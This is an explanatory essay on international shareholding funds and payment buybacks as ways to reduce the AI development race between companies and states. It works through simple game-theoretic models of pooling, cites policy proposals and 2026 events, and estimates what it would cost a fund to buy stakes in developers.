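# International funds that share the gains and risks of transformative AI, and payments to developers for leaving dangerous work

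## What the funds and buybacks are meant to do

Two kinds of proposal would change what states and companies stand to win or lose from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In one, many states hold shares in the leading AI developers through a common fund, so that each state's return depends far more on how the whole industry does than on which developer comes first. In the other, a developer is paid to give up a dangerous line of work. Both assume that some of the danger in AI comes from the contest to build it, and that money can alter the contest. No group of states appears to have set up such a fund. So far there are proposals, some economic models, a few national schemes and precedents from other fields.

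### Why developers and states race

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did, or more. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) uses the term this way and gives the example of a world in which output soars while wages plummet. In these proposals, a developer is a company or state project building the most capable AI systems. Its host state is the state that can subject it to law and force. For most leading developers, that is the United States or China.

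The first to build transformative AI may collect most of the rewards. A company could take the market, and its host state could gain a military and diplomatic advantage over every other state. Much of the pay at AI companies is equity, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out, so the personal wealth of the executives making the decisions also depends on capturing the technology's value. Developers also make the case for haste to governments. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as China's, arguing that AI will soon be powerful enough to alter the balance of power among nations.

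The result can be a race in which each developer cuts safety or caution to avoid finishing behind the others. Testing a model, securing it against theft and finding out why it misbehaves all take time. A developer that skips these steps finishes sooner and keeps the advantage for itself, but if the model escapes control or helps someone build a weapon, the harm also falls on rivals and on people in countries that have no developer. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calls this the hazard externality, because each company gets the benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger that speed adds. Safety audits do not remove this externality. In September 2026 six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord contains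 no penalties and no limit on speed.

How far safety would fall in a race is less certain. *Superintelligence 28*, a set of reading-group notes on Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, argues that a self-interested developer would usually spend something on safety, though too little, because the winner has to live in the world it creates. In the same notes, Miles Brundage doubts that the trade-off between safety and capability is as simple as often assumed, since customers may reward careful firms. That is probably right for everyday faults, but it is harder to see how customers would punish a company for a catastrophe that has not yet happened.

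### Shares, funds and buybacks

A share is part ownership of a company, and it ordinarily carries a right to profits and a right to vote. Shareholders may receive profits as dividends, which are cash payments from the company, or may benefit when the company reinvests the profits and the share price rises. Their votes give them a say in electing the board and in some large decisions. A company can separate the two rights, for instance by giving its founders shares with ten votes each and selling the public shares with one vote or none. This matters for a fund that rival states own together, because a host state might let foreigners draw dividends from its most strategic company long before it let them choose the directors.

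A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a government owns. The usual model in discussions of AI is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which Alaska created by constitutional amendment in 1976 and funds from oil revenues. A common fund would belong to several countries, hold shares in several developers, and pay out to its members. Fortune (2026) describes AI companies as "high-growth and cash-hungry", and such companies have little reason to pay dividends, so for some years the members might own a large asset on paper and receive almost nothing from it.

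In AI safety, a buyback is a payment to a developer for giving up a specified dangerous line of work. The developer may go on selling its existing products, and its shareholders may stay the same. This is unrelated to a buyback in finance, in which a company buys its own shares from its shareholders. That gives each remaining share a larger claim on profits but leaves the company's work unchanged.

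A buyback also differs from a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty under which states would halt dangerous advances in AI while keeping today's safe applications available. A buyback targets the same work but tries to pay developers enough to make stopping worthwhile. Each policy may need the other to work. Payment alone encourages leakage, the movement of dangerous work from developers who stop to those who carry on or enter the field. A ban could limit this, but developers and their investors would have strong reason to fight it unless they were paid.

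### Other ways to spread the benefits

Owning shares is only one way for a country to benefit from AI built elsewhere. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines "benefit sharing" as any effort to widen or speed up other countries' access to AI's economic or other benefits. It sorts the options by what countries receive: the inputs for building AI (computing power, data, skilled people, knowledge of training methods), the use of finished systems, or money.

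Countries can use inputs and access immediately, but both carry risks that money mostly avoids. A state that receives computing power might build something dangerous with it, or join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Access through a company's own servers is easier to police, but the provider can withdraw it, which would leave a country that has rebuilt its public services around a foreign system worse off than if it had never had the system. Access also does not help people who cannot get online or afford a subscription. Dennis and colleagues estimate that about a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet, and calculate that in January 2025 a year of a $20-a-month chatbot subscription cost at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries.

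AI profits could be shared internationally in several ways. The simplest is for a host state to tax them and raise its foreign aid. This needs no new institution, but the donor's legislature can reconsider the aid in every budget, and donors have a poor record. In 2023, only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations aid target of 0.7 percent of national income. Companies could instead give away part of their profits directly, or governments and developers could pay into a global fund that makes grants. A group of governments could also acquire shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends internationally, which is the option closest to a common fund.

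Dennis and colleagues see a particular merit in shareholding because the fund's value would rise with the value of AI companies and so, presumably, with the disruption that powerful AI causes. A country that lost much of its export income to automation would own an asset that was gaining value, which is a form of insurance that aid does not provide. The insurance is imperfect, however, because competition could keep developers' profits low even while their products put millions out of work, and the fund would then pay least to members that had lost most. Shares are also property, whereas aid is a promise that the donor can let lapse. To take shares away, the host state would have to seize them or strip them of value, which is more visible and more costly than letting aid lapse.

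### Why a powerful state would share

Dennis and colleagues identify three motives for benefit sharing, and a common fund serves some better than others. The first is economic growth in poorer countries. A fund helps if those countries are members, but they may not be if they have to buy membership. The second is technological self-determination, a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology on its own terms. Dividends contribute little to this directly, although a government can spend them on chips or training. The third is geopolitical. Leading states share benefits to win partners, to bring other countries under common safety standards, or to make losing a race less damaging. Most of the case for funds and buybacks as safety measures depends on this third motive.

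There is also a moral argument for sharing the gains that does not depend on anyone's strategy. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technologies, including people who contributed nothing directly to making them. They treat this claim as separate from any right to a say in how the technology is governed, though they think such a right probably exists too. Their main claim therefore bears on a fund's profit rights, and voting rights would need a separate argument.

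Justen's *Sharing the AI Windfall* (2024) gives the most detailed account of the geopolitical motive, treating AI's benefits as something the United States could trade. Allies might get monitored access to its best models in return for preventing the spread of weaponized AI. A coalition of states might adopt safety rules and use shared benefits to compensate members for the burden. Rivals might receive defensive technology in exchange for credible commitments to stop certain high-risk work, which would leave the leading project far enough ahead to slow down and test. Justen includes access to lucrative investment funds built on AI among the things the United States could offer. The precedent is the Marshall Plan, under which American aid rebuilt western Europe after 1945 and strengthened American alliances.

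Justen separates benefit sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, from power sharing, which shifts it. Suppose the United States wanted China to stop developing its most advanced systems. Money alone would probably not be enough, because China would have given up its programme while the United States kept both the technology and the ability to stop paying. China might reasonably ask for some control, such as a veto over major decisions. Justen concedes that the distinction is unclear and that very lucrative, irrevocable payments begin to look like power sharing too. A common fund with large holdings would be similarly hard to classify, even if its shares carried no votes.

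Two difficulties in this bargaining case apply directly to funds and buybacks. A state whose AI had given it overwhelming superiority could break its promises with few consequences, and others who foresaw this might refuse to deal at all. States that expect payment for slowing down also have a reason to speed up first, so that they have more to sell. Justen thinks such risks are manageable with careful design but does not yet have a full answer to them. Wiaterek and Snoeij object to the strategic approach itself. They argue that benefit sharing that serves American or Chinese aims is likely to concentrate power further in those two countries and leave most of the world choosing between suppliers.

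### From windfalls to shareholdings

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed that AI far beyond human ability should be developed only for the benefit of all humanity. He suggested that firms could adopt a windfall clause, a promise to give away part of their profits if these became extremely large, and that states could agree to share the excess if one of them came to produce nearly all of the world's output. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) developed the company version into a full policy proposal. Under these schemes, the winner would share its gains after winning. By 2025 the discussion had moved towards ownership in advance. Dennis and colleagues described the intergovernmental shareholding, and *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) argued for development by companies whose shares any foreign government could buy, including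 rivals. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* instead recommends a single project modelled on Intelsat, the satellite organisation that many governments owned jointly. In 2026 the proposals nearest to legislation or a deal were national. The Wire China (2026) described reported talks between the Trump administration and OpenAI about a government stake, and between a Chinese state-backed fund and the developer DeepSeek. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, the American senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to create a US fund through a one-time 50 percent tax payable in stock. National funds of this kind could make a race worse, since each government would then have a financial stake in its own country's developers.

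### Three developers

A simplified example shows the difference that common ownership makes. Imagine three developers, each worth $1,000 billion, of which $400 billion is the value of ordinary business and $600 billion reflects the chance of reaching transformative AI first. These figures are illustrative, though the total is not far from OpenAI's valuation in March 2026, which Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* gives as $852 billion. The split is an assumption. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* says only that a significant portion of the value of large American technology companies is tied to their AI prospects.

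Suppose also that the three have equal chances, that one is sure to succeed, and that the winner takes the whole prize. A one-in-three chance worth $600 billion implies a prize of $1,800 billion, ignoring the discount investors apply for risk and delay. After the race, the winner is worth $2,200 billion and each loser $400 billion.

| Holding | Value before the race | If developer A wins | If B or C wins |
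|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent of developer A | $300 billion | $660 billion | $120 billion |
| 10 percent of each developer | $300 billion | $300 billion | $300 billion |

A 30 percent stake in developer A would be worth $540 billion more if A won than if it lost, while the common fund would be worth the same whichever developer won. The fund's members would still gain or lose with the industry as a whole. If the prize were twice as large as investors expected, their holding would be worth $480 billion, and if nobody reached transformative AI, it would be worth $120 billion. A catastrophe that destroyed all three companies would make it worthless, whichever developer had caused it.

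A modest fund might change little in this case. If the fund holds a tenth of each company, the pooled share, meaning the fraction of the winning developer's gains that is divided among all members, is also a tenth. Members divide $180 billion, and the winner's other shareholders keep $1,620 billion. Each developer's managers therefore have almost as much reason to hurry as before. A buyback acts on those managers more directly, but a developer that left the contest and kept its ordinary business would give up $600 billion and would presumably want at least that much in return.

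### The order of decisions

A designer therefore has to work out first how large the pooled share should be and whether any attainable size would slow a race, and then decide how to obtain the shares. Fortune lists who would choose the companies and where the money would come from among the questions an American AI fund would have to answer. Both are harder to settle when several governments are involved. The members then have to divide profits and votes, not necessarily by the same formula, and find some assurance that host states will honour foreign holdings once they are valuable enough to fight over.

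A fund also needs a rule for losses. Share prices may fall, but a developer could also cause harm that far exceeds its own value. Limited liability, which caps shareholders' losses at what they invested, would then leave the victims to bear the rest. Buybacks come after these questions because what a developer will accept depends partly on who owns it and what those owners could lose. The buyer has to plan for leakage and for holdouts, parties that refuse an offer because their position becomes more valuable once others have accepted.

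The British magazine Prospect warns that a US government with hundreds of billions of dollars in AI shares would have strong incentives to see the companies succeed and to avoid regulating them aggressively. A common fund would give every member the same conflict of interest in writing and enforcing safety rules, including states that now have no financial reason to go easy on a foreign developer.

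## Whether shared ownership would slow a race

A common fund reduces the reward for finishing first. Whether that slows a race depends on how the remaining reward compares with the fear of disaster. A small example with invented numbers shows how the two trade off, but the result depends heavily on those numbers.

### A race between two states

Suppose two states each control a developer and compete for a prize worth 100. In a disaster, the prize would be destroyed and each state would lose a further 100. Each state can be careful or fast. The risk of disaster is 5 percent if both are careful, 15 percent if one is fast and 25 percent if both are. If only one state is fast, it wins 80 percent of the time. If both choose the same speed, each is equally likely to win.

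If two states are both careful, each can expect 42.5. A 95 percent chance of an even bet on the prize is worth 47.5, and the risk of disaster reduces that by 5. If one of them switches to speed, it can expect 53. A state whose rival is already fast can expect 2 from care and 12.5 from speed. Speed is better by 10.5 in both cases, so both states go fast, and each can expect 12.5 instead of 42.5.

Now let a fraction s of the prize go into a pool that the two states split equally, whoever wins.

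| A state's choice | Expected value | No pool | 5 percent pool | 50 percent pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, rival careful | 42.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| Fast, rival careful | 53 − 25.5s | 53 | 51.7 | 40.3 |
| Careful, rival fast | 2 + 25.5s | 2 | 3.3 | 14.8 |
| Fast, rival fast | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

A state gains more from taking care than from going fast only if the pooled share, s, exceeds about 41 percent, whatever the other state does. A pool of 5 percent, the size of one stake proposed for the US government, reduces the gain from going fast only from 10.5 to 9.2, so both states still go fast.

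The threshold is high because pooling reduces only one of the two effects of speed. A state that goes fast alone shifts 25.5 of expected prize from its rival to itself, but it also raises the risk of disaster by ten percentage points, an expected loss of 15. Pooling shrinks the gain but not the loss, so care becomes worthwhile once less than about 59 percent of the prize remains outside the pool.

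The threshold is very sensitive to the assumed danger. If each state lost 200 in a disaster instead of 100, a pool of 2 percent would be enough. If each fast state added five points of risk instead of ten, the pool would have to reach 72 percent. Pooling can remove a reason to hurry, but states will slow down only if they fear disaster themselves. Those that thought the danger slight would race for whatever part of the prize was left outside the pool.

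### How pooling lowers enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out an early model of an AI race that later work cites and extends. Several teams compete, each with a capability drawn at random. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score finishes first, and its safety level is the probability that its project succeeds. If the project fails, there is a disaster and every team gets nothing.

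A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's at 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and his co-authors call enmity. If enmity is 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and if it is 1, the team regards a rival's success as no better than disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must cut its safety to just below s − Δ. It would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ, whereas letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. These payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e. If the leader were any safer than that, the runner-up would overtake it, so the leader chooses that level (or full safety, if its lead is larger than e). With two teams, and capabilities spread over as wide a range as safety, the risk of disaster is 67 percent at an enmity of 1 and 42 percent at an enmity of 0.5. With five teams and an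 enmity of 1, it is 83 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects. Sharing profits is another way, and Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) calculate its effect in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. In their version of the race, the winner gives a fraction τ of its prize to good causes. The developers' "donation enmity", d, measures how bad they consider that use of the money, again on a scale where disaster is 1. The race then proceeds as before, except that enmity is reduced to (1 − τ)/(1 − τd) of its original value.

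The same formula applies to a fund. If two sides with an enmity of 1 split the pool equally, the winner gets back half of what it pays in, so d is 0.5. The following figures combine that value with the risk formula in *Racing to the Precipice* for the two-team race just described.

| Pooled share | Enmity after pooling | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 67 percent |
| 5 percent | 0.97 | 66 percent |
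| 10 percent | 0.95 | 65 percent |
| 50 percent | 0.67 | 52 percent |
| 90 percent | 0.18 | 17 percent |
| 100 percent | 0 | 0 |

The risk falls gradually here because teams can adjust their safety in small steps, whereas the two states had only two choices. A small fund still does little, since pooling a tenth of the prize adds two percentage points of safety and most of the improvement comes only after more than half is pooled.

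### When developers would agree to pool

A developer that signs while its rivals stay out gives up money and gets nothing for it. Bova and colleagues therefore assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor has signed, so each developer only has to compare everyone being bound by it with no one being bound.

On that comparison, developers often gain by joining. This is true first of a clause they sign early, before they know who leads. In the race in the table, a full pool raises each team's expected payoff from a sixth of the prize to a half, because without the pool the race usually ends in disaster. In the milder race that Bova and colleagues use as their main case, with two developers and an enmity of 0.5, both gain by pledging the whole prize as long as their donation enmity is no higher than about 0.4. That limit rises as the race becomes more dangerous, whether through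 more competitors, higher enmity or a smaller role for skill. In crowded races, developers would sign even if they would rather see a rival win than give the winnings away. Bova and colleagues warn policymakers against making a race more dangerous to get signatures, since the negotiations might fail.

An agreement can also be worthwhile late in the race, when everyone knows who is ahead. Suppose the leader would otherwise run a 40 percent risk of disaster, and d is again 0.5. Pledging 57 percent of the prize would be just enough to make full safety the leader's best choice, and would raise its expected payoff from 0.60 to 0.71. A leader facing only a 10 percent risk would need to pledge 18 percent and would gain almost nothing. A leader so far ahead that it already takes every precaution would lose by joining. Its refusal does not reduce safety in the model, but countries that had been counting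 on the dividends would not receive them.

Because everyone must sign, each developer also has a veto, and the model leaves out what developers might demand for not using it. The model also doesn't settle whether the winner would pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a developer with a large enough windfall might be able to disrupt the legal proceedings against it. When they find that promises are credible, they mean only that developers would rarely wish they had no clause at all once they learned where they stood in the race.

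### The size of the effect in a calibrated race

Gan gives the most detailed numerical account, which models three developers in one country. Each divides its computing power among research into stronger models, safety research and serving customers. Gan fixes the safety share at 5 percent, so developers choose only how much of the rest goes to stronger models. The race lasts from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to the first that surpasses human experts in every field. Danger rises with capability and falls as safety knowledge accumulates, so a slower race can be safer. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out all three.

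Several of the inputs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a race at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Gan assumes that developers at full speed spend half their computing power on stronger models, and that half of the industry's final value is a prize they compete for. A year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a given rival by 2.5.

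Gan then compares the race with a common rule that sets a single research share for all three developers to maximise their joint value.

| Case | Computing power for stronger models | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
| The prize is half as large a part of industry value | 8 percent | 29 months | 49 percent |
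| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33 percent | 55 months | 12 percent |
| One common rule | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent |

The two middle cases show what a pool among the developers would do, although Gan does not present them that way. If the three developers pooled half the prize and split it equally, the share of the industry's value still open to competition would fall from half to a quarter. Pooling the whole prize would remove the contest, but developers would still go somewhat faster than under a common rule, because each would ignore part of the danger that its own speed adds.

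Gan explains the size of these effects with a hurdle, the monthly cut in danger that a developer would want before accepting another month of delay. Under the common rule the hurdle is 0.25 percent, which is the cost of waiting for money. A racing developer's hurdle is 8.3 percent. The cost of waiting accounts for 0.25 points of this, the neglected danger to others for 0.5, and the contest for the prize for the remaining 7.5. Pooling the prize reduces only the last part, in proportion to the share pooled, so pooling a tenth would lower the whole hurdle to about 7.5 percent. On Gan's figures, a developer with that hurdle would spend between 25 and 50 percent of its computing power on stronger models, and the probability of catastrophe would be between 66 and 75 percent.

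These results depend on their assumptions more than their precision might lead a reader to think. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that developers would race at the assumed speed, so we would expect the contest to account for most of the hurdle. The split between causes also depends on the order in which one removes them. Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule if it is removed first, but only 39 percent if it is removed second.

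The assumed probability of catastrophe matters more. If it is 25 percent at full speed, removing the contest first closes 69 percent of the gap; if it is 15 percent, 35 percent. Below about 12 percent, the contest explains none of the race, because impatience and neglect of others' losses are enough to make developers hurry. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Gan argues that the figure for this model should be higher because it applies to a full-speed race already under way. Even so, executives who privately believed a number in the survey range would have little reason to slow down because of a pool.

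The probability of catastrophe also rises with the number of developers, from 53 percent with two to 81 percent with four or five. A fund that spent its money on new national champions could therefore undo what pooling had achieved.

### Audits and pledges

So far governments and developers have mostly tried commitments that don't change what a developer gains by winning the race. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page White House accord of September 2026. Gan describes its four layers: each company is to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board review the findings. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly on safety standards.

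*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text leaves room for laws or regulations to follow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

In Gan's model the accord does not slow the race, because each developer still gains as much as before from speeding up. Audits might lead developers to devote more computing power to safety, but they would offset part of the benefit by also devoting more to stronger models. If all three raised the share for safety from 5 to 25 percent, they would also raise the share for stronger models from 50 to 75 percent, taking it away from customers. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent.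 With 25 percent on safety and a common rule on speed, it would be 4 percent. Gan does not model how well the monitoring would work, so an audit that caught a dangerous system in time could reduce the risk by more than these figures suggest.

A promise by one developer to slow down would do little better. If that developer alone adopted the pace of the common rule, its two rivals would cut their research share from 50 to 35 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 57 percent. That drop is about a quarter of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three.

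Many people inside the companies seem to see the problem in similar terms. The "Pacing the Frontier" statement of July 2026 says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 employees of leading developers had signed by the day after publication. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The statement does not ask any company to slow down now, or say who should bear the cost of slowing down later. A fund or a buyback might cover that cost, but verification tools would still be needed to show that the developers it paid had slowed down.

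### Restraint between rivals that watch each other

In Gan's model, each developer chooses a research share once and keeps to it, so none can reward a rival's restraint or punish its haste. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and public institutions, rises steadily but more slowly than the capability of a firm at full speed. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's.

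The outcome depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead of the threshold. When the danger is low, the firms race and cannot sustain permanent restraint, with both keeping to the threshold. When it is high, they can sustain restraint, and always racing is no longer stable. At intermediate levels of danger, both outcomes are stable because each firm does best to match what it expects its rival to do, even though both would be better off if they both held back.

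Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. The middle range runs from (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, measured as a rate of disaster per unit of time. Faster safety progress lowers both limits and so favours restraint. In one of the paper's examples, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the danger, at 0.9, falls between them. A firm with a small lead over a rival that always races would earn 0.3396 by slowing down until the rival caught up and 0.3448, or 1.5 percent more, by racing from the start, so it races.

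Fudenberg and Koh do not include a pool, but their payoffs suggest that pooling would reduce what one firm gained by breaking away. It would not change whether two firms that are level would rather race together or hold back together, because each would receive the same amount from an equal pool as from its own profits. In a case as close as the one above, even a modest pool might be enough to make both hold back. Where the danger is low and both firms prefer racing, a pool would have to overcome that preference.

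This picture is more hopeful than Gan's, largely because firms can see each other's work. A firm holds back because it expects its rival to notice and respond to any attempt to pull ahead. If each firm's work stays hidden for some time before release, a firm can race unnoticed and keep its lead after it is discovered. If safety progresses at half of full speed, a six-month delay in detection gives the racing firm a lead worth three months of full-speed work. In the middle range of danger, restraint can then last only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the delay.

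*Racing to the Precipice* reaches the opposite conclusion about information. In its model, the risk is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With two teams and an enmity of 1, the risk is 50 percent in that case and 67 percent when both teams know both capabilities. The teams choose their level of safety once, so learning that a rival is close can only frighten them into cutting corners. Developers that observe one another for years are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms. This favours a fund requiring its companies to disclose their internal progress, provided that the companies have also agreed to a limit they can be held to. Without a limit, disclosure might frighten a close runner-up into cutting corners, as in the older model.

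### Power that dividends cannot share

All of the calculations about pooling treat the prize as divisible. Bova and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and extend it to prizes such as market share and economic power. Military superiority is harder to treat this way, because a state that shared it equally with its rival would no longer have it.

In the two-state example, suppose that part of the prize of 100 is military or political power that goes entirely to the winner. The states can pool only the rest, but they still have to pool 41 percent of the whole prize before a state does better by being careful. If power makes up a fifth of the prize, they have to pool 51 percent of the remainder. If it makes up half, they have to pool 82 percent. If it makes up more than about 59 percent, even pooling all of the remainder is not enough.

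In a race between companies in the same country, most of the prize can probably be shared. Executives may want control or a place in history, but they compete mostly for money, and the sums are large. Basu reported that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and included a warning to investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A large pool could in principle change such a race.

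Between the United States and China, the part of the prize that cannot be shared is probably well over half. Nobody has measured it, but when developers argue to Washington for staying ahead, they talk mostly about the balance of power and little about dividends. Money buys some power, so a state that received large payments from a rival's success would be less exposed than one that received nothing. But each government may also see the other's dividends as money for weapons, which would count against the fund. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, where a team would rather have a disaster than see its rival succeed, though some officials in a real contest might hold something close to that view.

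A common fund therefore looks more promising as a way to slow companies, or a group of allied states, than as a way to slow the two leading powers. Between those two powers, it could at most make a verified limit on development easier to accept. Other assurances, such as the defensive technology that Justen would offer to rivals, address the fear of losing the race more directly than a dividend does.

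### Who receives the money and who sets the pace

In the models with a pool, the party that chooses the pace also pools its own winnings. With a common fund, the people choosing the pace would often not be the ones whose winnings are pooled. If the fund bought a tenth of each developer from outside investors, the founders and staff would keep the same stakes and still gain nothing from a rival's success. The states in the fund would have less reason to want a particular winner, but the people deciding how fast to go would have as much reason to hurry as before.

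The source of the shares therefore affects the race. If developers issued new shares to the fund without payment, or if a government took shares as a tax, the founders' own part of the prize would shrink, while a disaster would harm them personally as much as before. The two-state example suggests that shrinking the winner's prize can have a large effect on its own. If the pool went entirely to other countries and the two racing states got nothing back, being careful would become the better choice once the pool exceeded 51 percent, compared with 41 percent when the two states split it. In that example, what the winner gives up matters more than what the loser receives. Founders who sold some of their shares for cash would also have less to gain from winning, but the fund would have to buy those shares at a price that reflected the market's estimate of the prize.

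Alternatively, the members could use their authority over developers. A host state that drew income from every developer might be more willing to order its own to slow down. It already has the power to do this, and the fund would only mean that it lost less by using it. A member without a developer has nobody to restrain, so a fund's effect on a race depends little on how many countries join and mostly on the few that host a leading developer.

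*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives a wider list of conditions that help companies cooperate on safety: high trust, large shared gains from cooperating, small losses for a company that holds back when others do not, small gains from exploiting others' restraint, and large shared losses if everyone defects. A large enough pool can improve the middle three. It cannot create trust in other companies' conduct, and it does not increase the losses companies would suffer if they all defected.

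Askell and colleagues also question two assumptions behind most race models. The first developer may gain less than people expect, since later ones can copy its work, learn from its mistakes and enter when the rules are clearer. If so, developers already have less reason to rush, and a fund has less haste to correct. The race may also have no finish, in which case companies would keep competing to stay ahead, and one that fell behind could recover. A fund would then divide a continuing stream of profits, which competition might keep small, instead of a single prize. It would have to hold its shares for as long as the race went on.

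The same paper assumes that companies seek only profit. It presents this as a deliberately pessimistic simplification, because other motives generally push companies towards responsible development. That is plausible for an engineer who does not want to hurt anyone, but less safe to assume of a government, whose main motive besides money may be to avoid living under a rival's military superiority.

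## How a fund could obtain its shares

A common fund could obtain shares in developers in five ways. It could buy them or accept them as gifts. A host state could take them from its developers as a tax and pass them on to the fund. Several states could agree by treaty that each would make its developers issue shares to the fund. Or developers could promise to hand over money or shares if their profits became extremely large. If the fund buys shares, its members pay. The other four methods put the cost on the developers' shareholders, so someone has to get their consent or overrule them.

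| Route | Who pays | Who must agree | Speed | Effect on investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | The fund's members | Sellers, and any host state that screens foreign buyers | Months, for listed companies | Small, though heavy buying raises the price |
| Donation | Existing shareholders | Each developer | Uncertain; one set of talks has lasted over a year | A small loss, taken willingly |
| Levy paid in shares | Existing shareholders | The host state's legislature | Fast once a law passes | A loss as large as the levy, and fear of another |
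| Treaty allotment | Existing shareholders, unless host states compensate them | Every host state | Probably the slowest | The same as a levy |
| Promise triggered by profits | The winner's shareholders | Each developer | Quick to sign, late to pay | Small at first, large if the windfall comes |

### Buying shares

Until 2026 the leading specialist developers were private companies that chose their own investors. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, went public in June, and Anthropic followed on 19 November. Anthropic's first sale of shares to the public raised more than $81.3 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). The valuation in that headline includes shares promised to staff and others but not yet issued. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reported that trading opened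 at $111.50 a share, which briefly made the company worth more than $2 trillion.

OpenAI is still private. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on 1 December that the company was seeking up to $20 billion from investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had sought $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors were less interested than it expected. Anyone can buy shares in Meta or in Google's parent company, Alphabet, but most of the money would buy a stake in advertising businesses. Similarly, buying SpaceX shares also means buying a stake in rockets and satellites. PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026) put SpaceX's expected value at well over $1 trillion shortly before the company listed.

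| Developer | Can the public buy shares? | Valuation | Price of 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | $1,500 billion at the offer price | $150 billion |
| OpenAI | Not until 2027 | $1,250 billion, the company's target | $125 billion |
| xAI | Only by buying SpaceX | More than $1,000 billion for all of SpaceX | More than $100 billion |

In the three-developer example, a tenth of each company cost $300 billion. The real companies would cost at least $375 billion.

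Sovereign wealth funds together have enough money for a $300 billion purchase. The Fulcrum, an American news site, counts more than 100 such funds with over $10 trillion in total. Norway's is the largest single fund, at $2.1 trillion, and China's two hold about $3.5 trillion together. The purchase would take 3 percent of the worldwide total, 9 percent of China's two funds or 14 percent of Norway's. No cautious manager would put a seventh of a nation's savings into three companies in one industry, so several funds would have to buy the shares together. States without savings would have to borrow. At 4 percent interest, $300 billion of debt costs $12 billion a year, and the shares might pay no dividends to cover it.

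Some states already own part of the industry. Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority were among the investors in Anthropic's funding round of September 2025, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investor, has invested in OpenAI and xAI. Norway's fund holds small stakes in thousands of listed companies, including the large American technology groups. A state that holds shares in several rivals already has some of the diversification that a common fund is meant to provide. Such states could contribute shares they own instead of cash, which would lower the cost of starting a fund and avoid a rush to buy shares.

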